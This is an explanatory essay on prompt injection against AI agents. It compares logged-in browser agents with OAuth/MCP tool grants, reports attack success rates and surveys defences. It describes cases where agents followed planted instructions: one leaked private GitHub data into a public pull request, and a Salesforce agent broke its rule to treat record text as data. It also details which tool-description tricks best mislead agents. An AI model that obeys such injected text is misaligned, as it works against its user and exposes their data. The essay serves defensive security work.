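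A misled agent can leak private data through a single server if one grant covers both private and public places. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server. An attacker posted an issue containing instructions in a public repository. When the user asked their agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the user's private repositories and put details from them into a public pull request. The attack didn't require stealing the token or breaking into the server. A token that covered only the public repository would have prevented the leak.

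Hostile text can reach an agent through almost anything a server returns. *MCP-38* (2026) lists files, database records, responses from other programs and configuration files, and notes that an attacker can change this content over time.

Tool descriptions can also mislead an agent. *MCP-ITP* (2026) explains that the model receives them when a server registers its tools, before the agent has called any of those tools. A hostile server's description could therefore influence how the agent uses Alice's webmail tools. MCP doesn't tie descriptions to a fixed version, so a server can change them after review.

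The two routes compare as follows, if the agent's software adds no limits of its own.

| | Agent in a logged-in browser | Client with OAuth grants |
|---|---|---|
| Where hostile text can come from | any page or frame the agent reads | tool descriptions and content from connected servers |
| Which accounts the agent can use | every site where the user is logged in | connected accounts, within their scopes |
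| How data can leave | any form, message or web address | connected tools that send, publish or fetch |

Some attacks don't need to send data out. W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025) records a group discussion in which one participant compared them to cross-site request forgery against a home router, where the attacker wants to change a setting and doesn't need to see a response. The forwarding setting in Alice's webmail would be a similar target.

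### Why a valid scope doesn't show intent

The mail server's checks on a token show only that Alice allowed this client to send mail. She may have approved the scope on Monday, before the hostile email arrived on Thursday. To tell whether she wanted a particular message sent, the server would need to know what she asked the agent to do on Thursday, but that request is in the agent's conversation, not in the token.

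A test by the security vendor Reco shows that an unintended call can look ordinary. The testers planted a fake internal note in a customer record that an agent for Salesforce would read. The user wanted a follow-up message, but the note told the agent to look up an unrelated company's deals. The agent did so, explaining that it wanted to avoid interfering with an existing deal, even though its instructions explicitly said to treat text in records as data and never follow commands there. The agent had a tool for this kind of query, so a permission check on the query alone would have given no grounds to block it. This is a single case, so it doesn't give a success rate.

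Even a token limited to one message to the plumber wouldn't show whether Alice wanted the message to mention that her house would be empty all week.

Session cookies have the same weakness, and fixing bugs in a browser agent doesn't remove it. In *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) distinguishes bugs, which vendors can patch, from the authority an agent has while it works. Borah argues that two rounds of patches in 2026 did not reduce companies' exposure, because the agent kept the same authority.

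### How easily tools mislead an agent

In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a script that replaced a page's tools almost always succeeded. The researchers also tested the effect of each part of a tool's definition when the real tools stayed in place. For one task, they added a hostile tool named `audit_logger` and changed one field at a time. The attack succeeded in 93% of runs, averaged over three models, when the description told the agent to call the tool first. It succeeded in 87% when they only set `readOnlyHint` to true.

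The result for `readOnlyHint` should be read with caution because the tools compared also had different names. The name `audit_logger` may explain much of the difference, since the neutral tool was called `diagnostic_probe`. In the larger experiment, which covered four tasks, a tool with the same hint but a different name succeeded in only 6% of runs. In another part of the study, a tool with a plausible business name succeeded in 39% of runs without an explicit instruction to call it. An agent's software would therefore still have to deal with misleading names even if it ignored false hints.

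When the description contained the instruction, the attack's success also depended on when the tool appeared. The attack succeeded in 82% of runs if the tool appeared before the agent had read anything sensitive, but in 28% if the tool appeared just before the final action.

An advertising script can't register a tool on a remote server, because the server's operator supplies the tool list. But a hostile operator, or someone who has broken into the server, could write the same kinds of misleading tool names and descriptions.

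### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own browser agents. Willison (2025) reported the company's first figures for Claude for Chrome in August. Before Anthropic added safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases. Later tests compared results with and without safeguards.

| When | Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
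|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Summer 2026 | Opus 5, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1, 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

The November figures come from Anthropic, those for Opus 4.8 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

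Anthropic changed the environments and the attacks between tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable. The rise from 8.0% to 31.5%, for example, doesn't show that the newer model was easier to mislead. Within each row, however, the safeguards made a large difference.

None of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.3% could have produced that result. At that rate, an attacker who sent one email to each of a thousand such agents would mislead about three of them. The testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapted them to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards might do better.

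In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate of attacks varied with the attacker's training. An automated attacker had 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, with a safeguard scanning what the agent read. It succeeded in 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1. A version of the attacker with more training succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, and at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios.

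These percentages describe the whole product, in which an older model may answer if a separate filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1. In the browser test without safeguards, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions that had switched to an older model.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks against connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. OpenAI also gives a robustness score, where higher is better, instead of the share of attacks that succeed.

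### Are tools safer than clicking?

In some tests, agents seem harder to mislead when they call tools than when they operate a screen. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks taken from public competitions. Attackers try to make agents do things such as leak data or spend money. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where it operated a screen, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases where it called tools.

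The gap was larger for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

But in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 without the scanning safeguard, the order reversed. Automated attacks succeeded in 9.26% of coding attempts and only 0.07% of attempts on a graphical interface. Much of this difference may come from the older model, which answered 95% of the coding requests but only 10% of the graphical interface requests.

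None of these tests isolates the effect of the two designs. The coding, tool and screen tests use different tasks and attacks, and an agent that calls a tool might use either a cookie or an OAuth token. A direct comparison would give one model the same mailbox, task and hostile email, first in a logged-in page and then through a remote server with stated scopes. It would also need to measure what the agent managed to do after it was misled, since a scope doesn't make the model harder to mislead.

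### Limiting which sites and servers an agent can use

Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends several defences for agents that use WebMCP. Some are fixed rules in ordinary code, such as restricting the agent to origins relevant to the task. Others depend on a language model and can fail unpredictably. The guidance gives no measurements of how well any of them works.

Chrome's origin sets, described earlier, are one such restriction. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive sites, including banks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ask how Chrome decides which origins are relevant and whether hostile content could influence that decision, though the component that makes it doesn't see untrusted page content.

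In the W3C discussion, one participant proposed a fixed outer limit, such as the set of sites an agent may act on for a given request, with further checks inside it. Another objected that a shop inside the limit could still persuade the agent to overpay slightly. Since many people use the same agent, one successful trick could work on all of them. The first participant replied that this was a different problem, and that a shop selling an overpriced sweater was less frightening than one that could read your email.

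Another suggestion was to ask the user at the start of a task which sites the agent may read and act on, and to treat the agent as logged out everywhere else. This would make logged-in browser sessions more like OAuth grants, though each approval would still cover the user's whole account on a site.

Remote clients can use a similar restriction. Zhou and colleagues explain that the MCP host manages the connections and enforces access control. The host could therefore connect only the servers a task needs. If it disconnected Alice's note-taking service while the agent worked on her email, the agent couldn't publish her messages there. The host could reconnect the service for a task that involved notes and no untrusted mail.

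### Marking untrusted text

A technique called spotlighting marks text from outside sources so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. Chrome for Developers describes two versions. In the first, the agent's software puts tags around the text. This adds little text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the email and make the rest appear to be outside the marked section. In the second, the software converts the text to Base64, an encoding that uses only letters, digits and a few symbols. This hides any fake tags but makes the text about a third longer. In both versions, the developer has to tell the model to treat the marked text only as data.

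The agent's software can use `untrustedContentHint` to decide which results from Alice's search tool to mark as untrusted. A hostile site can leave the hint out, so Chrome's sample instructions treat everything returned through WebMCP as untrusted. Chrome also recommends rejecting tool results above a fixed length, because more untrusted text gives an attacker more room to mislead the agent.

Spotlighting still relies on the model to obey the rule. Reco's agent had a similar rule and broke it. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside separate detection tools, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

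### Checking text and calls with another model

A classifier can scan text for an attacker's instructions before the agent reads it. Chrome recommends scanning both tool descriptions and tool results, and returning an error if the classifier finds an injection.

Another model, called a critic, can check what the agent plans to do. It compares the user's request with the tool's name and arguments, usually without seeing the text that may have misled the agent. Suppose Alice asked for a draft to the plumber. The critic might see these two calls:

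```text
draft(to="plumber@example.com", body="Ten is fine.")
send(to="stranger@example.net", body="Your reset code is 481 920")
```

The critic should allow the draft and block the message to the stranger. But the arguments can contain text copied from the hostile email, so the attacker may be able to influence the critic too. The check is also harder when the request is vague. If Alice had said "deal with my inbox", a critic might accept a reply to an unfamiliar address as part of the job. Chrome also suggests using critics to remove personal details that a tool doesn't need.

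Anthropic's auto mode checks both the text going into the model and the actions coming out, so an attack has to get past both checks. Auto mode is the safeguard behind the 0% result for Fable 5.1, but that test didn't measure how much each check contributed.

### Keeping reading apart from acting

Classifiers and critics try to catch an agent that someone has misled. A stricter approach prevents the part of the agent that chooses actions from reading untrusted text at all. For Alice's reply to the plumber, it could work like this:

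1. A planning model reads only Alice's request. It decides to find the plumber's last message, extract the proposed time and draft an acceptance to the plumber's saved address.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns a date and time in a fixed format.
3. Ordinary code checks the format and puts the values into the draft.

Hostile text in the message could make the reading model return the wrong time. But it couldn't add a forwarding rule or a second recipient, because neither is in the plan and the reading model can't call tools.

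This approach suits tasks that the planner can work out in advance. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever the plumber's message requires, the next action depends on the untrusted text, so the separation fails. Roesner and Kohlbrenner discuss related systems that isolate parts of an agent, track where data came from or enforce policies outside the model. One of these, ceLLMate, enforces policies that websites provide for browser agents, so it depends on each site's developers to write a correct policy.

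OAuth scopes can help enforce the separation. The reading program could have a token with only `mail:read`, and the acting program a token with only `mail:draft`. Even if hostile text completely controlled the reading program, the mail server would reject any draft that program tried to write. Two programs that share Alice's logged-in browser would use the same session cookie, so the agent's software would have to enforce the separation itself.

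In the W3C discussion, a participant who works on MCP suggested combining the routes. The agent would read web pages in an untrusted context and get access to the user's account separately, through MCP's authorization process. A hostile page would then have no logged-in session to exploit. This works only if the two parts exchange limited information, such as a date. If the reading program instead returned a summary in its own words, the summary could contain the attacker's instructions, and the acting program would have a valid token to carry them out.
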